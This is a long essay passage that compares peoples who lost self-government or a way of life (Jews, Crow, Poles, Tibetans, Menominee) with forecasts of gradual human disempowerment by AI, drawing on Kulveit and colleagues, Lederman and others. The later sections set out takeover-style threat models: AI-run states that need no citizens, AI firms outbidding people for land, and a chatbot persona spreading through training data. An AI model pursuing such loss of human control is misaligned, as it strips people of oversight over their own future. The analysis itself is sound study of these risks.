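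Some historians think Yerushalmi drew the contrast between memory and history too sharply. Robert Bonfil argues that medieval Christians did not write history in the modern sense either, so the Jews were less unusual than they seem. Amos Funkenstein points out that medieval rabbis knew that customs and institutions changed over time, and took this into account in their rulings. Myers, in *Remembering Zakhor*, doubts that this awareness was very strong, since a sixteenth-century rabbi who cites one from the thirteenth may treat him as a colleague rather than a man of another age. These objections do little to weaken the point that ordinary Jews learned about their past mostly through ritual.

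Yerushalmi did not think historians could repair this memory once it had decayed. It had depended on a network of beliefs and institutions to pass it on, and he saw its decline over the last two centuries as a symptom of that network breaking down.

### Courts, taxes and schools

Yudka also underrates how much Jews decided for themselves. In much of the medieval and early modern world, Jewish communities governed many of their own affairs. Posen Library's *Jewish Communal Organization in the Early Medieval Muslim World* describes courts that settled civil disputes under Jewish law, where women sued for divorce and defended their property. Communities in Christian Europe collected their own taxes, partly for the king and partly for themselves. COJS's *Communal Organization* mentions bitter arguments about who should pay how much.

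The most developed system was in Poland. Each community had a governing board, the kahal, which ran its courts, charities and religious institutions and helped pay for poor children's schooling. From about 1580, delegates from four regions met twice a year at the big trade fairs as the Council of the Four Lands. According to Posen Library's *The Council of the Four Lands*, its work included running a court, dealing with debtors, approving books for publication and collecting the taxes that Jews owed the Polish state. A sister council in Lithuania, founded in 1623, made rules for elections, trade, education and dress. The councils were not run by rabbis alone. In one Four Lands regulation, printed in Early Modern Workshop's *The Early Modern Jewish Parliament*, junior rabbis are accused of meddling in economic matters although they pay no taxes.

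This was self-government without sovereignty, and much more of it than most First Nations bands in Chandler and Lalonde's study had. But Polish rulers allowed it because it was useful to them. The Council could organize help after the massacres of 1648 and 1649, in which Cossack rebels and their allies killed many thousands of Jews, but it had no army to prevent them. In 1764 the Polish parliament abolished the Council. According to WordDisk, the reason was undelivered taxes. Parliament had also decided to tax Jews by the head, so it no longer needed the Council to divide up a collective tax.

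Self-government could be hard on individuals too. A community's strongest penalty was to forbid its members to deal with someone, and a person under such a ban might have nowhere to go except the church. Amsterdam's Jewish community banned the philosopher Spinoza in this way in 1656.

European states that made Jews citizens, starting with France in 1790 and 1791, usually expected them to give up their separate courts and powers of taxation. In 1789 the count of Clermont-Tonnerre, a French deputy, had said that France should refuse the Jews everything as a nation and grant them everything as individuals. Jews gained a vote in the larger society but lost much of their control over their own communities. The unravelling of Jewish memory that Yerushalmi describes began at about this time, which fits the view that the old institutions had sustained that memory. But citizenship also gave Jews new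 books and careers, and many were glad to leave the old communities.

### Was it enough?

Leon Pinsker, a doctor in Odessa, had hoped that Jews would become equal citizens of Russia. He changed his mind after the pogroms of 1881, and the next year he published *Auto-Emancipation*. He argued that a people without a country seems to others like a ghost, still walking about after its death, and that people fear ghosts. Jews lived everywhere as guests, with no country where they were the hosts, so any rights they had were a favour that the host country could withdraw. Pinsker thought that neither good behaviour nor better arguments would change this, and that Jews needed a territory of their own, though he did not insist on Palestine.

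Daniel Boyarin, a Talmud scholar, and his brother Jonathan, an anthropologist, defend the opposite view in *Diaspora: Generation and the Ground of Jewish Identity* (1993). They suggest that diaspora may be the most important thing Judaism has to offer the world, because it shows that a people can keep its identity without controlling a land. In their view, a group that insists on being different does little harm while it has no power over others, but becomes dangerous once it runs a state where others must live. They accept Zionism as an emergency rescue but think that a permanent Jewish state subverts Jewish culture instead of completing it.

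The Holocaust is the strongest evidence for Pinsker's argument. Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, and when 32 governments met at Évian in 1938 to discuss the refugees, almost none offered to take many more. A Jewish state with open borders would have given them somewhere to go, though it would not have guaranteed their safety. Poland had a state and an army, and Germany overran it in weeks. But more than 700,000 Palestinians lost their homes in the war over Israel's founding, which is the kind of harm the Boyarins have in mind.

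Pinsker and the Boyarins are partly answering different questions. Pinsker asks what keeps Jews alive and safe, while the Boyarins ask what lets them go on being Jewish without ruling anyone else. Diaspora institutions preserved a way of life well for more than a thousand years, but they failed to protect people when a powerful state decided to kill them. Neither position offers much comfort to someone who cares about both safety and preserving a way of life.

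The philosopher Simon Rawidowicz wanted Jews to stop choosing between Israel and the diaspora, and thought both should flourish. In an essay of the late 1940s, he called the Jews "the ever-dying people". Jews see themselves as "constantly on the verge of ceasing to be", he wrote, as the historian Daniel Schwartz quotes him in Sapir's *The Mystery of Jewish Resilience*. Rawidowicz found that nearly every generation in the diaspora had believed it might be the last, and he thought this fear had done some good, because people who expect the end work to prevent it. By his reasoning, the Crow elders' worry about the next fifty years doesn't mean that the Crow are finished.

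### Tibetans and Poles

The Dalai Lama had practical reasons for asking the rabbis his questions. He fled Tibet in 1959 after a failed uprising against Chinese rule, and about 80,000 Tibetans followed him into exile. They rebuilt monasteries in India, opened their own schools and elected a parliament. No state recognizes their administration as a government, so this too is self-government without sovereignty. The administration covers only the exiles, and the great majority of Tibetans, who live under Chinese rule, have no say in it.

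The exiles depend on one man much more than the Jews ever did. The Dalai Lama gave up his political role to an elected leader in 2011, but he is still the one person whom Tibetans both inside and outside Tibet revere. Tibetan Buddhists believe that each Dalai Lama is reborn, and senior monks search for the child. The Chinese government claims the right to approve their choice. In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognized a six-year-old boy as the Panchen Lama, another leading figure. The Chinese government took the boy into custody and installed a different one.

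On 2 July 2025, a few days before his ninetieth birthday, the Dalai Lama announced that the institution of the Dalai Lama would continue after his death. He had earlier said that Tibetans could let it end if they no longer wanted it, but he now cited appeals from Tibetans and other Buddhists to keep it. He said that the Gaden Phodrang Trust, which his own office set up, has sole authority to recognize his successor, and that nobody else may interfere. China rejected the statement. Two children will probably be recognized as rival successors, and even an undisputed successor would need about twenty years to grow up. The Jewish patriarchate, held by the descendants of Gamaliel, lapsed in the early fifth century, and Jewish life continued without it because by then Jewish law did not depend on the patriarchs.

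The number of Tibetan exiles in India is also falling. Indian government figures reported in 2018 showed about 85,000, down from 150,000 seven years earlier, as people left for Europe and North America and few new refugees arrived. A Tibetan nurse in Toronto may be much better off than her parents, but her children will probably go to a school where nobody else speaks Tibetan.

Poland shows how a people can hold together without a state if it stays on its land. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country between 1772 and 1795, and it did not become a state again until 1918. Just before the first partition, Rousseau had advised the Poles that if they could not stop their neighbours from swallowing them, they should at least make themselves impossible to digest. One of his models was Moses, who had given a wandering people customs that kept it distinct.

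The three empires treated their Poles differently, which allows a rough comparison. From the 1860s Austria let them run schools, universities and a regional parliament in Galicia. Russia crushed uprisings in 1830 and 1863 and then imposed Russian in the schools, so Poles taught one another in secret. Marie Curie attended one of these illegal courses in Warsaw. Prussia made children say their prayers in German, and in 1901 pupils in Września refused. Poles remained Polish in all three parts, so self-government was evidently not essential. They had the advantages of living together in large numbers, mostly on their own land, and of having a Catholic Church whose priests spoke their language and whose faith set them apart from Orthodox Russians and Protestant Prussians.

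The Poles also became a different people. In 1795 "the nation" mainly meant the nobility, and many peasants did not think of themselves as Poles. By 1918 most Polish-speaking peasants did, thanks partly to teachers and newspapers. The Poles regained a state largely because all three empires ruling them collapsed in the same war, which secret schooling could not have brought about.

### The peoples who left no one to ask

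Jews, Tibetans and Poles can explain how they stayed together without a state, but their advice is less reliable than it seems because peoples who dissolved can't give their own accounts. If a hundred exiled peoples had prayed, kept festivals and taught their children the old stories, and ninety-nine had dissolved anyway, the one that survived would still credit those practices.

Schwartz describes several explanations of Jewish survival that compete in this way, and the one case can be made to fit each of them. Spinoza credited other people's hatred of Jews, together with rites such as circumcision that kept Jews apart. The historian Gerson Cohen instead credited Jews' readiness to borrow languages and ideas from their neighbours, and believers have credited God.

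Peoples that started from a similar position but disappeared are more informative. Nebuchadnezzar destroyed the Philistine city of Ashkelon in 604 BCE and Jerusalem in 586, and deported people from both to Babylonia, where records show that both groups settled. The Judeans kept their identity and some returned, but the Philistines vanish from the records within about two centuries. Assyria had earlier deported people from the northern kingdom of Israel, who worshipped the same God as the Judeans, and most of them disappeared too, so religion alone was not enough. The Judeans may have brought more written law and prophecy with them, or the timing of their exile may just have been luckier, since Persia let them go home after two generations.

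Many Jews also stopped being Jews. After 70 the Sadducees, the party of the Temple priesthood, disappeared along with several other groups. In *The Chosen Few* (2012), the economists Maristella Botticini and Zvi Eckstein estimate that the number of Jews fell from about five million in the first century to little more than one million by the seventh. They attribute much of the fall to war and general population decline, but also to conversion by farmers, who gained little from paying for the schooling the rabbis required for their sons. The ancient figures are very uncertain. If the argument is roughly right, though, the Jews who remained were mainly those whom the new way of life suited, because many of the others had left.

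The Forward cites the Jews of Kaifeng, China, as proof that Jews could live Jewish lives without the Talmud. They did so for centuries, but their last rabbi died in the early nineteenth century and the community largely dissolved. Some descendants still identify as Jews. The community had a few thousand people at most and was far from other Jews, so it might have dissolved even with the Talmud.

The Samaritans survived without adopting the rabbis' solution. They follow their own version of the Torah and never replaced sacrifice. They still slaughter lambs each Passover on Mount Gerizim in the West Bank, under hereditary priests. They were once numerous, but after failed revolts against the Byzantine Empire and centuries of conversion, fewer than 200 remained in the early twentieth century. There are now around 900. Their survival suggests that a people can last for two thousand years by staying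 near its holy site, though the Samaritans nearly died out.

It is also unclear how much the descendants of vanished peoples suffered. The great-grandchildren of the Philistine exiles presumably spoke Aramaic, farmed along the canals and worried about the same things as other Babylonians. They may have been no unhappier than the Judeans living nearby, who were still mourning Jerusalem.

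## How writers on AI use these cases

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, argue that people will live well in a future that may look empty to us. The descendants of the Philistine exiles would fit this argument. The philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes the two men's reasons in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025). Amodei writes that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and imagined that a well-fed technological society like ours had no purpose. Altman grants that future jobs may look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but has "no doubt" that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

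### What a hunter could know about our lives

They are surely right that people misjudge lives unlike their own. A Crow warrior of 1860 would probably have found little to admire in organizing a museum exhibition, yet in 2020 a Crow leader told Nina Sanders that she had counted coups by doing it. But Amodei's hunter is imaginary and is judging strangers, whereas Plenty Coups and Pretty Shield belonged to a real hunting people and were talking about their own lives. Pretty Shield could be right that she didn't understand the life she was trying to live, even if her great-grandchildren understand theirs. So the argument offers little comfort to people who have to live through the change.

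Amodei's example is also about the descendants who did best. Most people in rich countries descend from people who gave up hunting thousands of years ago, usually slowly. Peoples who gave it up within a lifetime have had a harder time. In Greenland and Nunavut, suicide rose mainly among people who grew up after the move into settlements, and the reservations of former bison nations still had lower incomes in 2019. Lost purpose may explain only a small part of this. Still, these are the closest real cases to Amodei's example, and they are not evidence that the grandchildren will be fine whatever happens.

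Amodei's optimism is conditional. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says his earlier, hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. He now calls the transition to powerful AI turbulent and doubts whether our social and political systems are ready for it.

Amodei also argues that a task does not become meaningless because an AI could do it better, an argument Manton (2024) reproduces in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*. He says that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and that they enjoy many activities that have no economic value. He concedes that people can at present still contribute through comparative advantage, which makes it worth paying them for some things even if others are better at everything, and that some find meaning in this.

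The weavers of Marienthal support half of this argument. Presumably few of them were outstanding weavers, yet they wanted their jobs back. They lost interest in things when nobody needed their weaving at all. They had plenty of time for activities with no economic value, but borrowed half as many library books as before. They were also poor, so people with a good income and nothing they had to do might cope better. The best evidence on that is the Rohingya experiment, in which a simple job improved people's well-being more than the same money without a job.

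### Grief for something that may be better gone

Lederman agrees with Amodei and Altman that a world where people's work isn't needed could be better overall, but about once a week the thought of it fills him with dread. He grew up believing that one way to live well was to discover something. If machines discover everything first, nobody can live that way. He now thinks that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think less of Fleming's life, because he still saved many people.

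Lederman finds it harder to give up work that meets other people's needs, because he thinks such work is good in itself. But it would be perverse to want disease and hunger to continue so that someone can be useful, and he points out that many people hate their jobs. People would still have their families and friends, and art better than any we have now. They could also take on difficult projects that nobody needs, as marathon runners do, or try to understand what machines had already discovered. He concludes that these goods would more than make up for the loss, though he would still grieve for it.

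His historical parallel is Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Its dialects have separate words for each stage in preparing a chestnut, and every hundred yards of the path behind one village to the summer pastures has its own name. The young people don't speak the dialect, and they drive up too fast to name the places. Their elders are sad about this but don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

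This case is a good example of people who grieve for a way of life and still prefer what replaced it, but it is also one of the mildest. The villagers kept their homes and their right to vote, no government agent took their children away, and the young people who left mostly did so for better lives. The change took decades, whereas Lederman worries that AI could compress a century of change into a few years. He has told readers that he meant to discuss only the best case, and that who will share in the gains is a more important question.

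Lederman writes that the new generation will know how to live in a world changed by AI, and that only people his age will struggle. He is probably too confident about children. The closure of American car plants seems to have hurt young men most, though few of them had worked there for long. Lederman also says that neither he nor his parents would know how to be proud of a life devoted to games, art and friends. If so, his generation may find it hard to teach children what to be proud of, as Crow fathers did when they could not pass on a warrior's skills.

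### Workers in the transition

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026) considers the period when AI has put some people out of work but many others still have jobs. He accepts that work matters so much to us only because of how we live now, and that people who grew up without it might live well. But he rejects the common reply that displaced workers can find meaning in hobbies, family or civic life. While society still honours paid work, people who lose it are likely to see themselves as failures. They have also spent years building their identities and projects around a particular occupation. A displaced designer may know that music is worthwhile but have neither the training nor the desire to live for it. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem".

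He distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. If self-driving lorries replaced truckers within a few years, a trucker would suffer both, as Crow warriors did. The weavers of Marienthal suffered mainly a meaning whack, since other mills were still running. Even so, most of their families stopped expecting anything of the future. A sudden loss can evidently do a lot of damage even when the occupation survives elsewhere.

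Scripter relies on Case and Deaton when he says that losing work in America is literally deadly. Lost work does contribute to some deaths, but studies so far attribute only a small part of the rise in overdoses to it. The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl suggests that some people can take up a new occupation quite late in life, as the sixty-year-old who catalogued local history did. But this was a paid job, so his case doesn't show that an unpaid hobby would have done as well.

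Scripter discusses an argument that applies Lear's account to work. On this view, paid work organizes Western societies much as hunting and war organized Crow life, so mass unemployment could make it hard to understand what a meaningful life would be. Scripter thinks this explains too little about individuals, because an economist who loses her job to AI might understand what happened and still feel the loss just as much. Lear could reply, as he did to Dreyfus, that people can understand a lost ideal and still get no guidance from it, and the economist may be in that position.

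It is not yet clear how many people AI has put out of work. Scripter cites a 2025 Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found signs of displacement in entry-level jobs. The more dramatic claims he cites are forecasts. Amodei has warned that AI could automate around half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and researchers at the AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI could take over much of AI researchers' work in 2027. David Autor and colleagues wrote in 2021 that industrialized countries would have more job openings than workers for the next two decades, but that was before the release of ChatGPT.

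If the Stanford study is right, AI has first affected people trying to start a career, while Scripter mostly describes people who have spent decades building a life around one. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job in programming is more like Sword Bearer's teenage followers, who grew up admiring war honours and came of age just too late to win them.

### Merit and counting coups

*On Preservation*, by the editors of the American magazine of ideas The Point, is more concerned about lost concepts than lost jobs. It argues that merit helps people in modern liberal societies decide what deserves honour, roughly as counting coups did for the Crow. People can argue about who has merit and how much it should count only if they can tell what someone has done. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it easy to pass off a machine's work as one's own. Children who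 grow up with a machine offering to help with every task may come to see doing the work themselves as a hobby, like using a typewriter.

The editors think authenticity, expertise and deliberation are at risk too, if people come to care only whether an essay or a piece of code works. They ask what would remain of romantic love if nobody could explain why it matters that the lover wrote the letter themselves.

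Writers on AI take from Lear the premise that a concept becomes unintelligible when the practices behind it end. The Crow record supports a weaker claim. Crow men could no longer earn coups on the reservation, but they still knew what a coup was, as the honours for Sword Bearer and Joe Medicine Crow show. Similarly, a teacher who complains that a pupil cheated with a chatbot is still using the idea of merit. She can't find out who wrote the essay, whereas the Crow could have judged a coup but nobody could perform one.

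A teacher can partly solve her problem by having pupils write in front of her. Chess players have faced stronger machines for much longer. As Lederman points out, a computer beat the champion Garry Kasparov more than twenty years ago, yet chess has never been more popular. (He also sympathizes with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who retired after losing to a Google program, because even the best human player would now face "an entity that cannot be defeated".) Playing chess well still has merit because spectators care who made the moves. One of Lederman's readers objects that with art and other intellectual work, people mostly want the finished product. If that is right, The Point has more reason to worry about novelists and programmers than about chess players.

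The Point's editors think the comparison with the Crow misleads in one respect. An outsider can see the end of the old Crow life as a brutal loss that progress required, though the editors call this disputable. But some AI enthusiasts want to merge people with machines, and would give up the human reasoning and imagination that any people needs to have shared ethical concepts. Plenty Coups could hope that later Crow would find new ways to live well, but in the worst case with AI, there might be nobody left who could do that. The editors therefore recommend preserving existing practices now, for example in classrooms and reading groups without digital technology, instead of hoping that something like them will return.

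The history of language revival supports this advice. Māori began reviving their language while many older speakers were alive, and they have got much further than the Miami, who had to start from dictionaries. But people also need others to speak with in ordinary life. One of the editors' examples, a reading group in the Catskills, is closer to an evening class than to a preschool where everyone speaks only Māori.

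### A lively culture with little influence

People might keep their idea of merit and live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In *Does meaning require authorship?*, a blog post on Amodei's essay, Théophile Gervet asks what role humanity would still play if AI drove science, technology and the economy. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this in their account of gradual disempowerment, where they compare human culture in a milder version of that future with many Indigenous cultures in North America today.

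Kulveit and colleagues describe these cultures as in some ways more vibrant than ever. Artists combine old methods with new tools, people share cultural knowledge through digital media, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet the same cultures are marginal within the states around them. If human culture as a whole ended up in a similar position, AI systems would make most entertainment and teaching materials, and human artists would sell to small markets or direct machines that did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues say that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideologies and addictive entertainment. In the past, ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it. In a more extreme future, AI systems could keep spreading such ideas no matter how much the ideas harmed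 people.

The comparison describes the arts fairly but leaves out how Native Americans are doing. They die in middle age at much higher rates than white Americans, and many of their languages have few speakers. Much of this may come from poverty and poor health care, which a rich future could avoid. Still, the example can't show that life at the margins is harmless.

The example also differs from the forecast because Native peoples in the United States have revived their arts and ceremonies mostly while regaining some control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing it. The Crow between 1890 and 1934 are a closer match, and their record is mixed. They started Crow Fair under a government agent, but their Sun Dance did not return until after that period.

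In *Memetic Capture* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo thinks cultural loss is harder to resist than economic or political loss. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. Cultural change is "self-concealing" because it also changes what people want, so they may never feel that they have lost anything. The Crow did notice their loss, and so did the children in Whitbeck's survey, although most of the losses happened before they were born. But the children had relatives who remembered, and they knew who had taken the land. People whose culture changes gradually might have neither advantage, and then their contentment would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing. For now people do seem to notice, since The Point lists several new insults for contemporary culture, including "slop".

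## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Most of what killed people in the past cases would be missing from a prosperous future run by AI. Plains families went hungry after the buffalo disappeared, gonorrhoea left couples on Simbo childless, and the Taíno died of forced labour. Officials took Native children to schools where staff beat them, which is the best-documented way the harm reached the next generation. Gradual disempowerment requires none of this, so the AI case is much less severe in these respects.

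Land and children could still be at risk in less direct ways. Under what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy without anyone having to seize them. The Crow lost part of their reservation in a similar way, after the government divided it into plots that individuals could sell. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. A child who learns mostly from machines may learn less from her parents, but she still lives with them, and they can turn the machines off.

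Plenty also makes displacement by AI easier to bear, provided people get a share of it. The payments to Cherokee families did their children a lot of good, and a very productive economy could afford much larger payments. But most people now get their share as wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. People would need another source of income by then, and they would have more bargaining power if they arranged it while employers still needed them.

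### Assault or side effect

The United States meant to take Crow land, whereas people could lose their influence to AI without anyone intending it. But earlier peoples also lost ways of life as a side effect of what others wanted. The hide hunters wanted leather, and the government wanted electricity when it built the dam on the Columbia River that flooded Celilo Falls, a major Native fishery, in 1957. In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte quotes a senator who thanked "our Indian friends" for their contribution, the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew".

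If nobody intends the loss from AI, nobody has much reason to ban the ceremonies or languages that might help people recover, which would be an improvement on the Crow's position in 1890. But it would also be harder to know whom to ask for relief. The exiles at Wybalenna could petition Queen Victoria about a bad commandant, and the Crow could lobby Congress to keep their reservation closed to settlers. When thousands of firms each replace their staff because their competitors have done so, there is no single decision to appeal. I don't know whether these differences make the loss from AI less or more severe overall.

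### Nobody outside to join or ask

People displaced by AI would have fewer ways out than members of a defeated people had. Plenty Coups's advice to learn what the white man knew helped to some extent, because a Crow who learned the law, as Robert Yellowtail did, could argue a case as well as a white man. A person who somehow learned everything an AI system knows would still work more slowly and cost more. Other people escaped by leaving the defeated group, as many Jews did by converting. Displaced humans could not leave humanity, unless one counts the merging with machines that some AI enthusiasts want.

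Native Americans have had to live among people who took their land and then looked down on them, and a displaced worker today feels like a failure partly because others still have jobs. If everyone lost their role to AI at once, people should feel less inferior, because their neighbors would have lost theirs too. The feeling wouldn't vanish, since the people who owned the AI systems would probably be very rich and very visible.

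If AI displaced all of humanity, recovery would also be harder, because there would be no other people to help or to learn from. By contrast, Quakers helped the Seneca get back two reservations, a Shoshone leader directed the Crow's new Sun Dance, and Hawaiians copied the Māori preschools.

AI might not disempower everyone at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". It expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and politics differ so much. A country that kept people in charge for longer could then take in people from elsewhere or show other countries how to do the same. Whyte mentions a small precedent in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, where some Anishinaabe, a group of Great Lakes peoples that includes the Potawatomi,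 escaped American rule by finding asylum with other Anishinaabe in Canada.

### Systems that learned from human writing

The officials who governed the Crow in 1885 knew few Crow stories, whereas today's AI systems have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may preserve and teach much of it. Someone who wanted to revive a language would then have far better material than the word lists Daryl Baldwin found among his grandfather's belongings. But preserving things isn't enough to keep a way of life going. The war shields in the Field Museum did little for the Crow until Nina Sanders exhibited them.

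The culture that AI systems pass on could also change in the process. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online and newspapers wrote about it, so this text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality lasted partly because machines could reproduce it easily. If machines did most of the writing and reading, ideas might spread because machines could easily reproduce them, even if they were bad for people. It is too early to tell whether people displaced by AI would lose less meaning because the systems were trained on human culture. That training may help small peoples least, because they wrote little of the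 text.

### Warning and speed

Yellow-Bear warned the Crow that the buffalo would disappear while they still had time to prepare, but they couldn't have saved the herds. People today have been warned about AI, and for now they also have votes, jobs and money, which they might use to influence what happens. This is probably the most hopeful difference.

The value of being warned depends on whether people can refuse together. A firm that refuses AI alone may lose its customers, and a person who refuses alone may lose touch with friends who talk and work through it. AI is also hard to refuse because much of what it offers is pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people can't easily get unlimited patience and affection from other people, and a machine can supply a version of both. Whyte retells an Anishinaabe story in which people are warned that they will have to judge, in one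 era after another, whether newcomers are showing them the face of kinship or the face of death. The warning does not make the judgement easy, since in one era the newcomers make tempting promises that lead to suffering.

Waiting could also make refusal harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for a skill once they think a machine will soon have it, which may be well before the machine does. A country that changed its mind after twenty years might have few human engineers or accountants left to take the work back.

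The speed of change matters most to the generation that lives through it. Whyte quotes the Nishnaabeg writer Leanne Simpson, who says Indigenous peoples have always been able to adapt, but that when change is this fast, "our stories and our culture and our oral tradition doesn't keep up". The Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier also thinks speed is a big part of why Inuit have had trouble adapting. Nobody knows how fast the change from AI will be. If AI replaces most work within a few years, the change will be as abrupt as the end of the buffalo, which would make it more severe than the one in the Italian valley Lederman describes. If it takes fifty years, people will find it easier to live through but may not notice what they are giving up.

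### Whether people could recover

By Whyte's account, the Menominee of Wisconsin once moved with the seasons through about 10 million acres, and the United States left them a reservation about one-fiftieth that size. They built a timber business there and take care not to cut more than the forest can replace. In 1954 Congress voted to end the tribe's legal status, and the company that took over the tribe's land later began selling lakeside plots to outsiders. Ada Deer and other Menominee lobbied against this, and in 1973 Congress restored the tribe's legal status. The tribe now has a college, which Verna Fowler founded, and is bringing back the sturgeon that settlers' changes to the rivers had wiped out.

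The Menominee had three advantages in this fight. They still had a valuable forest, they could vote and lobby as American citizens, and Congress could repeal its own law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists similar conditions for people who have handed decisions to AI. It argues that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment if people still have real decision rights, some alternative to the systems they rely on, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

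Peoples also recovered because their rulers needed them or fell from power. The US Army wanted Crow scouts, Polish kings wanted the taxes that the Council of the Four Lands collected, and Poland itself returned when the three empires ruling it collapsed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a state run and guarded by AI would not need its people for soldiers or taxes, and might not collapse even if it failed to meet their basic needs. People could then lose what every recovery in these cases relied on to some degree. I think this is the main reason the AI case is more serious.

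It is also a forecast, and people have wrongly predicted permanent loss before. Rivers expected some Melanesian islands to lose their entire populations, and the anthropologists who collected for the Field Museum thought Native American civilizations were dying. They saw a steep decline and assumed it would continue to the end. Writers on AI could be making the same mistake, although they at least have a specific reason to think the usual causes of recovery would stop working.

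*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that Kulveit and colleagues make a mistake of this kind by treating people as onlookers. According to the paper, they include only feedback that makes things worse, and assume that AI-assisted security forces would hold off any revolt. Workers have often organized against new machines. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The paper cites hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI, as early signs of similar resistance. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the Luddites were.

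The past cases support this only in part. The Luddites lost, after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The Crow lost most of their land but blocked some bad deals by lobbying. In Marienthal, though, unemployment made people less active in politics, so losing work does not reliably make people rebel.

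A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage because studios couldn't yet make good films without them. So resistance is most likely to succeed early, when many people will still think the danger is exaggerated. *Why do we need social singularity?* acknowledges that disempowerment might continue quietly for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and by then it could be too late for a strike to put pressure on employers. The paper also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped traps created by new technologies, but that doesn't guarantee they would escape one created by machines cleverer than people.

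Even a permanent loss of political control might not stop people from rebuilding a shared idea of a good life. The rabbis did so under Roman rule, and the Myaamia and Māori revivals began at home and in preschools. Such efforts mainly required time, some adults who cared, and rulers who left them alone. A rich society without much work would give people more free time than the rabbis had. But tolerance can end, as it did for Europe's Jews, and people with no leverage could do little to stop it. A permanent loss of control therefore threatens people's safety more clearly than their sense of what is worth doing.

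### Is humanity a people?

The comparison also assumes that humanity, like the Crow, has a way of life and a history of its own making. The Point's editors grant that modern societies have nothing like the coherent beliefs and practices of the Crow in Plenty Coups's youth. Humanity as a whole shares even less. A Catholic nurse in Manila and a Mongolian herder judge their lives by different standards, and AI might end one's way of life and hardly affect the other's. This diversity gives some protection, because a single change is unlikely to make everyone's standards useless at once, the way the end of hunting and war nearly did for Crow men.

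It is also doubtful that "humanity" has been writing its history together. Whyte cites the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the word "human" often stands for one group, the Western middle class, which presents itself as the whole species. Oliver-Cormier's dissertation on climate fiction, *Against New-Worlding* (2025), objects on similar grounds to treating global crises at the scale of "humanity as a whole". On this view, a warning that humanity may lose control of its future mostly describes what would happen to people who now have some control, and a Rohingya refugee has very little to lose.

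Most citizens of rich countries already have little political influence. Thirteen chiefs spoke at the Crow council of March 1890, about one for every 240 people counted in the 1885 census. A member of the US House of Representatives represents more than 700,000. An ordinary Crow could probably have named a relative who had a say in the tribe's affairs, but an ordinary American today almost certainly has no relative in Congress. If AI systems took over Congress's decisions, ordinary Americans would lose only the tiny influence they have now.

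Someone might still care about belonging to a country that governs itself, as Stilz's imaginary Libyans do, even if her own vote never decides anything. But people differ a lot in how much this matters to them. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the modern Western belief in individual freedom as a central source of meaning would have baffled many earlier cultures. A devout person who thinks that God directs history may not feel that people ever directed it.

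I expect most people would mind the loss of authorship itself less than the Crow did, and much less than losing a job or a place in their town. They would also lose, without feeling it, the protection they get from being among the millions of people whom governments and firms need. Peoples who only recently won back some control, such as the Greenlanders and many American tribes, might mind the loss of authorship most.

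### Using other people's losses as a warning

Many Indigenous people dislike serving as an example of what might happen to everyone else. Whyte makes this objection most fully in his work on climate change, where he criticizes stories of a coming apocalypse for putting the catastrophe in the future and so leaving out peoples who have already lived through one. In the nineteenth century the United States moved some Potawatomi about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Plains. Whyte (2019) points out in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that they had to adjust quickly to an unfamiliar climate and ecosystem. He thinks his Anishinaabe ancestors would see the present as a dystopia. When Indigenous peoples appear in apocalypse stories at all, they are the last remnants of an older world, whom well-meaning outsiders can rescue or learn from. Whyte says this treats them as resources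 "for the advancement of humanity".

He also distrusts claims that a crisis is unprecedented and urgent, because he thinks they discourage people from looking for lessons in the past and make them more willing to accept harm to others. One of his examples is a plantation at Mount Elgon in Uganda that was meant to offset carbon emissions from Dutch power companies. The Ugandan wildlife authority drove out the Benet people who lived there, and according to the Indigenous leaders Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004.

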